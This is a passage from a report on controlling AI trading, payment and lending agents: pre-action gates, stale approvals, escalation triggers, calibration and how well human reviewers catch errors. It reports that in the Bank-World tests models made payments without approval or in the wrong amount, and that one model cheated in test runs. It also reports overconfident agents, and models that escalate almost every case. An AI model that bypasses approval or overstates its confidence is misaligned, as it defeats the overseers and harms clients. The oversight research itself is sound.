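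### From proposal to log entry

Suppose the portfolio agent has traded $4.55 million of its $5 million daily limit and wants to buy 9,000 more shares of a company. It last saw the price at $50, so it expects the order to cost $450,000 and fit exactly. A gate could process the order as follows:

1. *Receive.* The agent fills in fixed fields: the account, the share, buy or sell, the quantity, the highest price it will pay, and a unique order number. The gate rejects free text, incomplete orders, and any order number it has already processed.
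2. *Refresh.* The gate gets the current price, the fund's holdings, its open orders and the day's total from the firm's own systems. The share now costs $52, so the order is worth $468,000. If the latest price is too old, the gate does not pass the order.
3. *Test.* The gate applies the firm's prohibitions and hard limits first, so that nobody spends time reviewing an order that no approval could release. Then it applies the agent's own limits. The order would bring the day's total to $5.018 million, which is $18,000 too much.
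4. *Reserve.* If an order passes, the gate deducts its value from the agent's allowance in the same step as the test.
5. *Decide.* The gate passes the order, blocks it, or escalates it. Here it escalates, because only the agent's daily limit stands in the way.
6. *Log.* The gate records the order, its decision, and every price, position and limit it used, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation later.

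If the gate had used the agent's price of $50, the order would have gone straight through.

An order waiting for a manager's approval also needs a reservation, made against the fund's hard position limit rather than the agent's allowance. Suppose the fund can buy only another $2 million of a company before it reaches that limit. Two managers could each approve a $2 million purchase, and both approvals would be valid when given, but the two orders together would exceed the limit. The gate should reserve the remaining $2 million for the first order until its manager decides.

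*Agenra (2026)*, a language for writing agents' permissions, deducts the quota and uses up any approval before the action runs, so a crash in between cannot let the agent use the same allowance twice.

Some tests need more than arithmetic on a single order. Raven-Agent, the trading system in *Beyond Forecasting*, adds up all contracts that depend on the same event, because they could all lose together. The survey *Agentic Trading (2026)* lists limits on value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, one day in 100. The gate can compare this estimate with a limit as usual, but the result is only as reliable as the risk model that produced the estimate.

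A firm also has to decide what happens to an action if the gate itself fails. Reddy and colleagues let the action through so that a bug doesn't block valid requests. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a trading gate should block the action. An outage then stops sales too, as it does with a revocation service, so someone at the firm needs a separate emergency way to trade, with its own log.

### When an approval goes out of date

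An insurance example from Bhadane and colleagues shows why checking an action once is not enough. An agent may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the claim now needs a senior reviewer.

Testing the limit again just before payment would catch this, but not a change in something that no limit measures. In the second example, a senior underwriter approves cover for a property worth $8.2 million after reviewing three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. Then an inspector reports a fourth. The amount is the same and the underwriter still has the authority, but nobody has approved the policy with four exceptions.

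Their system therefore stores every fact and rule behind an approval. If any of these changes, the agent loses permission to act until the system decides again, with a new human review if the rules require one. Changing the fact back does not restore the old permission. The last check and the action must also happen as one step, so no new information can arrive between them.

In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system identified 15 approvals that later events had made invalid. It held 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to reconsider an approval. The replay shows that the mechanism does what its designers specified, but not how often approvals go out of date in a real firm or whether a simpler recheck would work as well.

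A strict version of this rule would be unusable for shares, because the price can change several times a second and every change would cancel the approval. The firm therefore has to set a tolerance. An approval to buy $800,000 of a carmaker's shares might stay valid for ten minutes, as long as the price stays within 1%, the fund's holding has not changed, and the carmaker has made no announcement. If any condition fails, the order goes back to the manager with the new facts.

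*AllPath* recorded a case near the edge of such a tolerance. The agent's rule was to take profits on shares in the chipmaker Micron above $1,050. Orders of this kind waited roughly 20 to 120 minutes for approval, and the sale went through at $1,038. A gate that enforced the original condition would have cancelled a sale that the owner had approved and may still have wanted. The agent later recommended in a note that such prices be treated as zones extending about 1% on either side.

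### SAGE-Fin

*Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) combines many of these ideas in SAGE-Fin, a design for financial agents. SAGE-Fin addresses cases where an agent's information is correct but does not justify the action the agent bases on it. For example, a report that a share has been rising may be accurate without giving the agent permission to buy.

Fixed code first turns the agent's text into a proposal of a declared type, such as a live trade, a fee quote or a change to a risk rule. The type determines what evidence the proposal needs. The evidence required for a live trade includes a fresh price, an estimate of slippage (the gap between the expected and actual price), results from testing the strategy on data not used to build it, and the user's authorisation.

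SAGE-Fin records anything missing or out of date as "coverage debt", which reduces what the agent may do. A trade with a fresh price but no slippage estimate becomes a simulated trade. More serious gaps block the proposal. This is especially useful with language models, because a model can write a confident paragraph that hides the gap.

If the proposal passes, the system issues a receipt for one exact order, for one account, up to a stated size and until a stated time. The part of the system that sends orders checks the receipt again under current conditions. Like the digest in *Provable Authority*, the receipt stops matching if anyone changes the order. A receipt for one step cannot be used for another. In one demonstration, budget had been reserved for an Apple trade, but the final check rejected the trade because its evidence was stale, it lacked risk controls and its text promised a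 profit.

The prototype does not record which receipts it has already used, so the same receipt could release the same order twice. *Agenra* avoids this by consuming the approval. A firm building on SAGE-Fin would need to add something similar before letting an agent trade.

The researchers ran five sets of rules on 616 cases they had written or generated themselves. Under the full rules, 587 of these cases should fail. The table gives the number of these that each set approved:

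| Rules | Wrongly approved, out of 587 |
|---|---|
| Natural-language instructions | 296 |
| Fixed checklist | 294 |
| Check for forbidden wording and missing evidence | 296 |
| SAGE-Fin without the final recheck | 61 |
| Full SAGE-Fin | 0 |

Tang and colleagues state that the zero is true by construction, because the full rules also define the correct answers. A separate prototype made the same decision in all 616 cases, which shows that they implemented the rules consistently. No language model took part, so the 296 for instructions does not measure how often a real agent would break them. The 61 extra approvals without the final recheck show what that step adds, but only for a set of cases the researchers designed partly to test it.

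The part of SAGE-Fin that checks replies to customers has also handled real requests at an unnamed digital-asset platform. An operations team separate from the developers gave it a strongly positive review, but the platform did not allow any figures to be published. The part that would control trades is still a prototype.

### AllPath

*AllPath* has the opposite strengths. It offers a small amount of evidence from one person's trading agent, which runs every day and has been in operation since August 2026. The agent's main account uses simulated money at live market prices, so its mistakes lose no real money. A second account mirrors the owner's real holdings, but the system cannot trade it, and the owner places any approved trade by hand.

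A program checks the agent's written trading rules against current prices every 15 to 60 minutes, without consulting a model. When a rule applies, the order either waits for the owner's approval or goes ahead without it, depending on a setting in the strategy file. In both cases, the order passes through a risk gate that caps the value of each order, the number of trades per day and the total exposure to options. The caps on value never block an order that closes an option position, because the designers thought that trapping the owner in a position would also be a hazard.

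Each night the language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the trading rules, which must pass separate checks. The strategy file must be identical to the one the model worked from, and the version number must go up. The proposal may not change the settings that decide whether a strategy is active or needs approval, so the agent can change when it sells but cannot give itself permission to sell without approval.

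For two and a half weeks, every change needed the owner's approval. For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed the checks, while changes the owner requested by chat still needed approval.

| Source of the change | Proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly review, with approval | 6 | 4 approved, 2 rejected |
| Nightly review, automatic | 56 | All applied |
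| Owner's chat, with approval | 57 | 53 approved, 1 rejected, 3 replaced by newer drafts |

The owner's first six decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, compared with about two minutes for the automatic changes. The code checks rejected none of the 119 proposals. The owner rejected two nightly proposals that had passed every check. Both were to buy more chip shares after a price rise, and the owner expected the price to fall back.

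Once the agent could add rules without approval, it added 19, and the owner removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. Some removals may have been part of a wider reorganisation, so the 11 rules were not necessarily all bad. But if the agent were handling real money, eight days would be a long time to follow a rule the owner would not have approved.

The study covers one account owner, who is also its first author. The two periods had different market conditions. Only 12 share orders went through the approval queue, too few to estimate how often a person catches a bad trade. The owner approved 11 of them. The study does not report the account's returns.

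### What a gate cannot detect

An agent can lose heavily without breaching a limit. All six models in *Prediction Arena* lost between 16% and 31% of their money on the exchange Kalshi. Someone who misleads an agent can also cause losses by directing how it uses the authority the limits leave it, and the gate only caps those losses.

The limit itself may be wrong. In *AllPath*, one Nvidia strategy was supposed to stop buying shares once the position reached 12% of the portfolio. The file gave the cap as 12, but the software measured positions as decimals, so the cap was 1,200% and could never apply. The nightly review found the error. Sending a test order just above each limit before the strategy goes live would find most such mistakes.

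A correct limit can fail if the data it relies on is false. For example, an out-of-date price file can make a large order look small. None of the 26 options systems that Wang and Saxena examined compared its market data with a second source. A gate could make this comparison and hold any order for which the two prices differ by more than, say, 1%, but it would miss an exchange's errors if both feeds copied that exchange.

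A missing or invalid number can also cause a gate to pass an order it should block. *AllPath*'s feed once supplied a closing price that was not a finite number, and the software caught it. In most programming languages, any size comparison with an invalid number is false. A gate that blocks an order only if its value is above $500,000 would therefore let an order with an invalid value through, while a gate that passes an order only if its value is at most $500,000 would stop it.

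A gate also does not react to an order that is never sent. For several days, all four of *AllPath*'s live strategies were marked as drafts, so the program was not monitoring them and their stop-losses (rules that sell after a price falls) were off. Every screen looked normal, and the owner found the problem by hand. The owner then added a permanent "not monitored" label to the screens.

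## What sends a decision to a person

The gate holds an action for a person only under conditions the firm has set. Most of the triggers so far have been amounts, such as the portfolio agent's limit of $500,000 per order. A $30,000 payment to a fraudster's account would be below a limit of that size, and so would a small purchase based on yesterday's prices. A firm therefore needs other triggers, but each one also sends some harmless actions to people.

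### What a trigger can measure

A trigger can measure the proposed action, the situation around it, the agent that proposes it, or the person it affects.

| What the trigger measures | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action: size | An $800,000 share order | Misses small mistakes and holds large routine orders |
| Action: irreversibility | A payment the bank cannot recall | Holds nearly everything a payments agent does |
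| Action: new counterparty | A supplier's new bank account | A fraudster makes the account familiar with a small invoice first |
| Situation: volatility | The market has fallen 5% today | Holds every order at the same time |
| Situation: stale data or a broken feed | The latest price is ten minutes old | Misses a feed that is current but wrong |
| Agent: uncertainty | The agent is 60% sure of a credit decision | Misses confident errors |
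| Agent: disagreement between models | Two models rate a borrower differently | Misses errors that both models make |
| Agent: drift | The agent reacts to trading costs more than it used to | Fires after many trades have gone through |
| Person: harm | A refused loan | Misses harsh terms on an approved loan |
| Person: request | A customer asks to speak to someone | Misses customers who do not know they can ask |

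The gate can work out most action triggers from the order itself. In its July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board's draft practices, JPMorgan Chase suggests setting escalation boundaries by an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact. None of these shows whether the action is a mistake. A fraudster can also prepare for these triggers, for example by getting a $50 invoice paid so that the account is no longer new when a $30,000 invoice arrives. The firm could treat an account as new for its first three months and hold any payment far larger than the earlier ones.

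Situation triggers help only if the person knows something the agent does not. If the price feed has frozen and the manager's screen uses the same feed, the manager will approve the order on the same outdated price. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026), which evaluates a design on constructed payment cases, therefore treats missing facts separately from approval. A payment above a threshold needs approval, but the bank must first resolve any evidence that is missing, disputed or assumed.

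A drift trigger concerns the agent as a whole rather than a particular order. In a synthetic test by Aldridge and Krawciw, a trading policy became six times as sensitive to trading costs while staying within its position limit. A monitor that used only the observed costs and trades took 55 periods to raise an alarm, or eleven weeks if each period were a trading day. A monitor that could also rerun the policy on altered costs took 7 periods. After such an alarm, the firm would have to lower the agent's limits and review its recent trades.

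The firm can combine triggers so that any one of them sends a decision to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives such a rule, which escalates a decision if the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the agent's own spending limit. But false alarms add up. If ten independent triggers each hold 1% of sound orders, together they hold almost 10%.

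### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an agent is about to pay a $20,000 invoice, and the firm will lose the full amount if the bank details are fraudulent. Let *p* be the chance of an error, *L* the loss it would cause, and *r* the chance that a reviewer catches it. Let *c* be the cost of the review and *d* the cost of the delay.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *p·L*. If a person reviews the payment, the firm pays *c + d* for certain and still loses *L* whenever the reviewer misses an error. The expected cost is then *c + d + (1 − r)·p·L*. Review is cheaper when

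*c + d + (1 − r)·p·L < p·L*

which simplifies to

*r·p·L > c + d*

Suppose *r* is 0.6, the review costs $10 of staff time, and the delay costs $60, perhaps from a lost early-payment discount. Escalating then costs $70 in total.

| Chance of error | Loss that review avoids on average | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $120 | Escalate |
| 0.5% | 0.6 × 0.005 × $20,000 = $60 | Let the agent pay |

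The break-even chance of error is $70 ÷ $12,000, or about 0.58%. If reviewers caught only 30% of errors, it would double to about 1.17%, and the payment with a 1% chance of error would no longer be worth escalating. A firm with weak reviewers would therefore escalate less, although improving the review might save it more money.

The formula leaves out the harm when a reviewer refuses a sound payment. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a fuller version that assigns the same cost to wrong human and automatic decisions. If reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of sound payments and each wrong refusal costs $500, a review costs about $10 more on average and the break-even point rises to about 0.67%.

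Yu and colleagues also allow the two possible errors to have different weights. Their model predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. They assume that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as having to do one review, and that a false warning is three times as bad. If reviewers make no mistakes, a person should check a "safe" prediction if its chance of error is above 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only if it is above 33%.

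Lending has a similar imbalance. A bad loan may cost the lender $20,000, while refusing a good one costs only the profit it would have made. The cost rule would therefore escalate few refusals, which is another reason to send every refusal to a person.

### When the chance of error is unknown

The cost rule needs a precise value for *p*. By the rule of three, the firm would need about 515 error-free payments of the same kind to show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.58%. It has made no payments to a supplier's new bank account. After 100 error-free payments, *p* could still be as high as 3%, and at that value a review would avoid an average loss of $360.

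Larger payments make this worse. For a $2 million payment, with the other numbers unchanged, the break-even error rate falls to about 1 in 17,000. The firm would need more than 51,000 error-free payments to show that the true rate is lower, and few firms have that many comparable payments.

In such cases a mandatory trigger should override the agent's estimate. This is consistent with the cost rule if the firm uses the highest value of *p* that its evidence cannot rule out, rather than its best guess. The firm can narrow the trigger as the evidence grows.

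Yu and colleagues automate part of this. If a case looks too different from the training data, their system raises the estimated chance of error to at least 50%, however confident the model is. When they applied the model to ten other river stations, the system flagged every case for review. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but this assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and have unlimited time. A bank that starts using its lending agent in a new country should similarly expect to review almost every case at first.

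### Learning when to defer

In 1970 the researcher C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should decline to classify a case because it was too likely to be wrong. Chow's rule depends on the program's confidence and a fixed penalty for declining, regardless of who handles the case next.

*Learning to defer*, which researchers developed from about 2018, also takes into account what the human expert is good at. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) summarises it as training the system's predictions and its rule for handing over cases together. Suppose a bank's analysts are good at spotting stolen cards but poor at spotting fake merchants. The system can send them the stolen-card cases and concentrate on learning to spot fake merchants itself.

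The method has two weaknesses in fraud detection. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) pointed out that the method would send every case to the best analyst, regardless of how many cases that person could handle. The method also needs the right answers for past cases, but a bank may discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase through. Lenders have the same problem, because nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

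Real analysts' decisions are also expensive to collect. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) therefore provided a fraud dataset with decisions from 50 synthetic analysts and realistic limits on their workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) combined workload limits with different costs for accepting a fraudulent application and rejecting a legitimate one.

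A bank that rents a language model usually cannot retrain it in this way. Yu and colleagues, among others, leave the model fixed and learn only the rule for handing over cases. Agents also work in several steps, so it matters when they hand over a case. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* treats escalation as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the system decides after each step whether to hand over the task or continue and learn more. The system there hands over to a stronger model rather than a person, but a bank could use the same idea to stop an agent before its first irreversible step.

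### How well agents judge their own accuracy

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on tasks that included predicting loan approvals. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The model usually received a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

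These choices give an estimate of each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, from the same developer. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning that they would escalate most cases even when told that such predictions were always right. If reviewers are perfect and delay costs nothing, the best threshold is 1 − *c/L*, or 75% when an error costs four times as much as a review. A bank that switched models without checking the new model's threshold could get far more or far fewer escalations than it wanted.

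Without the hint, the models' choices implied overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages hid some of the errors. On average, GPT-5-mini's choices implied an accuracy of 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the implied figure was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on content moderation.

Telling GPT-5-mini the cost ratio and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct escalation choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training a small Qwen model to calculate the expected cost raised its share to 100%, even on a type of task it had not seen in training. Without the hint about its accuracy, its share fell to about 84%, because it had not learned to judge its own accuracy and made up a figure.

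Longer tasks can produce larger gaps between predicted and actual success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to judge software repairs made by the same underlying model. Agents using Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate on average, but only 22% of the repairs worked. Across the three models tested, judging agents rated 72% of failed repairs at least 70% likely to succeed. That share fell to 45% when they were told to look for bugs. The study covered software repair rather than finance, and all three models now have newer successors.

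Stated confidence is no more reliable in the financial tests. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that a trading agent's stated confidence often sets the size of its position, so overconfidence can also make a bad trade larger. The survey cites KalshiBench, a test on prediction-market questions, in which every model was overconfident and extra reasoning made calibration worse. Stated confidence also failed to track performance in Alpha Arena, a trading contest between AI models.

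Calibration can be good, however. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two models were better calibrated than the human tester on multiple-choice questions, though newer models were not always better than older ones. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), Hathidara trained a small agent to predict whether its attempts at simulated household tasks would succeed. Training reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to below 12. The agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A lending agent with this skill could flag difficult types of application, but might not notice that it had misread a particular payslip.

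A firm can also correct the scores itself. If an agent is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the firm can treat a score of 90% as 70%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' scores were useful for ranking cases but needed this kind of correction before they could be used as probabilities.

Recalibration does not help if right and wrong answers get similar scores. Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, had two small open models predict share-price moves from news. For one kind of score, recalibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 47 percentage points to 3 or 4, but left the ranking of the predictions unchanged. Acting only above a fixed confidence threshold did not reliably improve accuracy in any of the 18 combinations of model, score and input they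 tested. Daily share-price moves are exceptionally hard to predict, so confidence scores may work better for tasks such as checking documents.

### The case for independent triggers

Shankar Siva, a governance and risk adviser, argued in a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board that the trigger for human intervention should not depend on the system being overseen. In some of the draft's examples, staff intervene when an output has a low confidence score or when mood-analysis software detects that a customer is frustrated. Siva objected that a system can be wrong and still report high confidence, in which case staff would not be alerted.

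Siva proposes checking whether three things are independent of the system: the trigger, the information the overseer gets, and the power to interrupt. The portfolio agent's $500,000 limit has an independent trigger, since the gate calculates the order's value from its own prices. The power to interrupt is also independent, because only the gate can log in to the broker. But if the portfolio manager sees only the agent's explanation of the order, the information is not independent, and the manager may approve a mistaken order that the gate correctly held.

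Siva also sees a risk to the wider financial system. If many banks rely on the confidence scores of one popular model, a fault in its calibration could disable their triggers at the same time.

The submission contains no data, but a later experiment supports part of it. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four models on simulated banking work. In nine of the tasks the agent had to get approval before making certain payments, but could make them without it. These are the results for attempts in which the agent went ahead with the payment:

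| Model | Paid without approval or in the wrong amount |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17 of 64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13 of 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 of 67 |

Some of these breaches were small, such as five payments by Sol that were $20.47 below the approved amount. In a larger one, Gemini transferred $51,800 with approval for only $43,650, after being told that its revised request was still pending. Grok's perfect record here is a poor guide to its general behaviour, since it cheated in about half of Gray Swan's test runs. Even when an agent correctly identifies that it needs approval, the gate has to block the action until approval is given.

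### The case for confidence scores

Independent triggers miss errors in decisions that look ordinary. If an agent misreads an applicant's income and approves a $40,000 loan, the amount is within its limit, the data feeds are working, and the applicant has no reason to complain. Catching such an error requires assessing the decision itself, and the agent's own uncertainty is an easy signal to start with.

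A simple confidence score can also work better than more elaborate measures. On familiar data, Yu and colleagues found that Chow's rule, which uses only confidence, imposed a burden equivalent to 0.416 reviews per day, compared with 0.567 for a system that combined six signals of risk. The combined system was slightly better at ranking errors but sent more cases to review.

Some researchers prefer a model's internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to an answer while generating it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that this measure was informative about the accuracy of a model's forecasts from stock news. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend it for fraud detection, because a criminal can probe an exposed score by varying transactions and watching the result. They send doubtful transactions to a person because declining them automatically would harm honest customers.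 But internal confidence comes from the system being overseen, so it fails Siva's test, and a bank that rents its model may not have access to it.

The two positions are compatible if low confidence can add an escalation but high confidence can never cancel one, as with the monetary ceiling. Siva's objection still applies in full to a firm that has no other trigger, or that relaxes its other triggers because it trusts the confidence scores. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage agents, suggests that confidence is more safely used to help people decide which files to check first.

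### Asking a second model

A second model provides a partly independent check on the first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. On general-knowledge and mathematics tests, this measure detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

However, models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong in one large question set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on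 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Asking the same model repeatedly is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question on a hard science test. The answers agreed strongly in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested a disagreement trigger on 60 fraud cases, 21 of which an investigating agent got wrong. The trigger sent a case to a person if the agent contradicted a fraud classifier whose score was clearly high or clearly low. It escalated two cases, both real errors, and missed the other 19 errors. The researchers designed the trigger after seeing the agent's mistakes, so it might do worse on new cases. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to escalate a case, but agreement doesn't show that the agent is right. A firm that wants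 a second opinion should at least get it from another developer's model.

### Missed cases and false alarms

A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but sends people more work that was already correct. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, measured this with questions about financial reports. One model answered each question, and a stronger one scored the answer from 0 to 1 and suggested revisions, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions under four rules for releasing an answer without human review.

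| Score needed for release | Released | Wrong answers released | Right answers sent to a person (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 in three rounds running | 869 | 71 | 90 |
| 0.95 in three rounds running | 821 | 61 | 125 |
| 1.00 in any one round | 250 | 3 | 640 |
| 1.00 in three rounds running | 13 | 0 | 870 |

The last column is based on an assumed accuracy of about 89% without review, as in the larger set of questions that Cho and Sun used for calibration.

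The best rule depends on the cost of an error. Suppose each review costs $10 and reviewers correct every wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs $50, the 0.90 and 0.95 rules each cost about $4,850 per 1,000 questions, and the rule requiring a single 1.00 costs $7,650. If a wrong answer costs $1,000, the 0.90 and 0.95 rules cost more than $60,000, while each of the 1.00 rules costs about $10,000.

A firm could not have chosen a rule from the scores alone. About 7% to 8% of the answers released under the 0.90 and 0.95 rules were wrong, even though a stronger model had given each a high score three times in a row. Cho and Sun's method therefore chose a rule using answers already marked right or wrong, with at most a 10% chance of choosing one whose released answers were wrong more than 5% of the time. With 1,000 marked answers, there was enough evidence to release anything in only 3 of 30 repetitions.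 With 5,000, the method chose the rule requiring a single score of 1.00 in 29 of 30. Like the results of certification tests, the guarantee lapses when either model is updated.

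## How well people review what is escalated

The cost rule for escalation depends heavily on *r*, the chance that a reviewer catches an error. The invoice example used an assumed value of 60%. A firm that has never measured *r* for its own reviewers cannot tell which escalations are worth their cost.

### What a meaningful review requires

Suppose the portfolio agent asks to buy $800,000 of shares in a carmaker. To judge the request, the portfolio manager needs information that the agent did not select, such as the fund's current holding and a price from a separate feed. The manager also needs a few undisturbed minutes, enough knowledge of the company to recognise a bad purchase, and the power to refuse safely. If every refusal leads to a complaint about a missed trade, while nobody traces a bad approval back to the manager, approving is safer for the manager's career.

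The Financial Stability Board's June draft summarizes these conditions as ability, authority and incentive, and suggests performance measures that reward good oversight decisions. EthicAI adds that reviewers should be independent of commercial targets, and that firms should define a reviewer's job, such as correcting errors or deliberately slowing the process, before giving the reviewer any authority.

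The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, proposed a similar test in March 2026 for decisions about individuals. According to EthicAI's summary of the draft, a trained reviewer must look at every decision before it takes effect, rather than spot-checking some, and must have the information and authority to change it. If a lender's review fails the test, the decision counts as solely automated even if an employee clicked "approve", and the applicant gains rights such as the right to contest it.

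Reviewers who lack these conditions tend to rubber-stamp proposals, which means approving them without a review that could change the outcome. Even conscientious reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The order screen had separate fields for the value of a basket of shares and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

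According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked the value before continuing, but looked at the one field that was wrong. A price feed had failed, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK supervisor of banks and large investment firms, counts 65 of these as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest as soft warnings. The trader could have cancelled the whole basket, but overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down. A second pop-up then gave the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

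| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

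Two monitoring teams also failed to stop the sales. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The other team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent its first email about 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader discovered the mistake after seeing a large and growing short position in a separate risk system.

The FCA fined the broker £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

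### Blocks and warnings

The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders whether or not anyone read the messages, but one click dismissed all the soft warnings, so they had no effect. The order also triggered the desk's $100 million soft limit for a whole basket. Without the price feed, however, the system could not calculate the total, so the message at the bottom of the list reported only that market data was missing.

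Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013. The same control in London would have cancelled every order in the incident. Citigroup added one there eleven days later and set it at $4 billion, almost 70 times the size of the trade the trader intended. A hard block can therefore leave ample room for ordinary business and still stop a gross error.

Automatic controls also need review. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage. Staff had raised the limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident.

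Like a soft warning, an escalation shows a person a message, and they can click to continue. Its main advantage is that someone other than the proposer decides. To keep that advantage, the firm should show each escalated order separately, put its total value at the top, and offer no "approve all" button. If the gate cannot calculate the value, it should hold the order rather than ask a person to guess.

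### Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

The closest evidence on *r* comes from a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers fixed their main analysis in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured whether people block actions in which an agent oversteps its task. One group of 34 people approved or blocked actions as the agent proposed them. Each person saw seven overreaching actions, 238 in total. The group approved 96 and so caught about 60%, the figure assumed in the invoice example.

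People in another group first wrote their own permission policies, then decided only on the actions those policies referred back to them. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw. The two groups saw different mixes of actions, so the difference does not prove that writing a policy makes people less careful. But in the randomised sample of 94 people, the share of overreaching actions blocked overall was 25 percentage points lower in the policy group than in the group that decided case by case (95% interval about 10 to 40 points). The estimate is imprecise because only 16 people in that sample wrote policies.

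Reviewers may miss errors because they check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A portfolio manager could likewise spend ten minutes on a company's news and price chart, and appear careful in a log of clicks, without noticing that the order is for a different company with a similar name.

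A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies. Participants who reviewed a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The time saved is useful, but the added confidence could do harm if a firm lets the agent do more because of it.

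People also review less carefully when they are tired or busy. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the task's risk and importance, but also to their trust in the agent and to time pressure. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A system that raised an agent's limit after 50 approvals in a row might therefore be giving the agent more authority because its reviewer was tired.

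None of these experiments took place in a bank. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, tested online participants who predicted loan defaults with the help of a risk score. The participants could not reliably judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions, and they did not adjust their reliance on the score to how well it performed.

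A broader review, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with the greatest losses in decision tasks. The combination tended to do better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. This favours escalating cases in which the reviewer knows something the agent does not.

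### Seventy-eight cases a day

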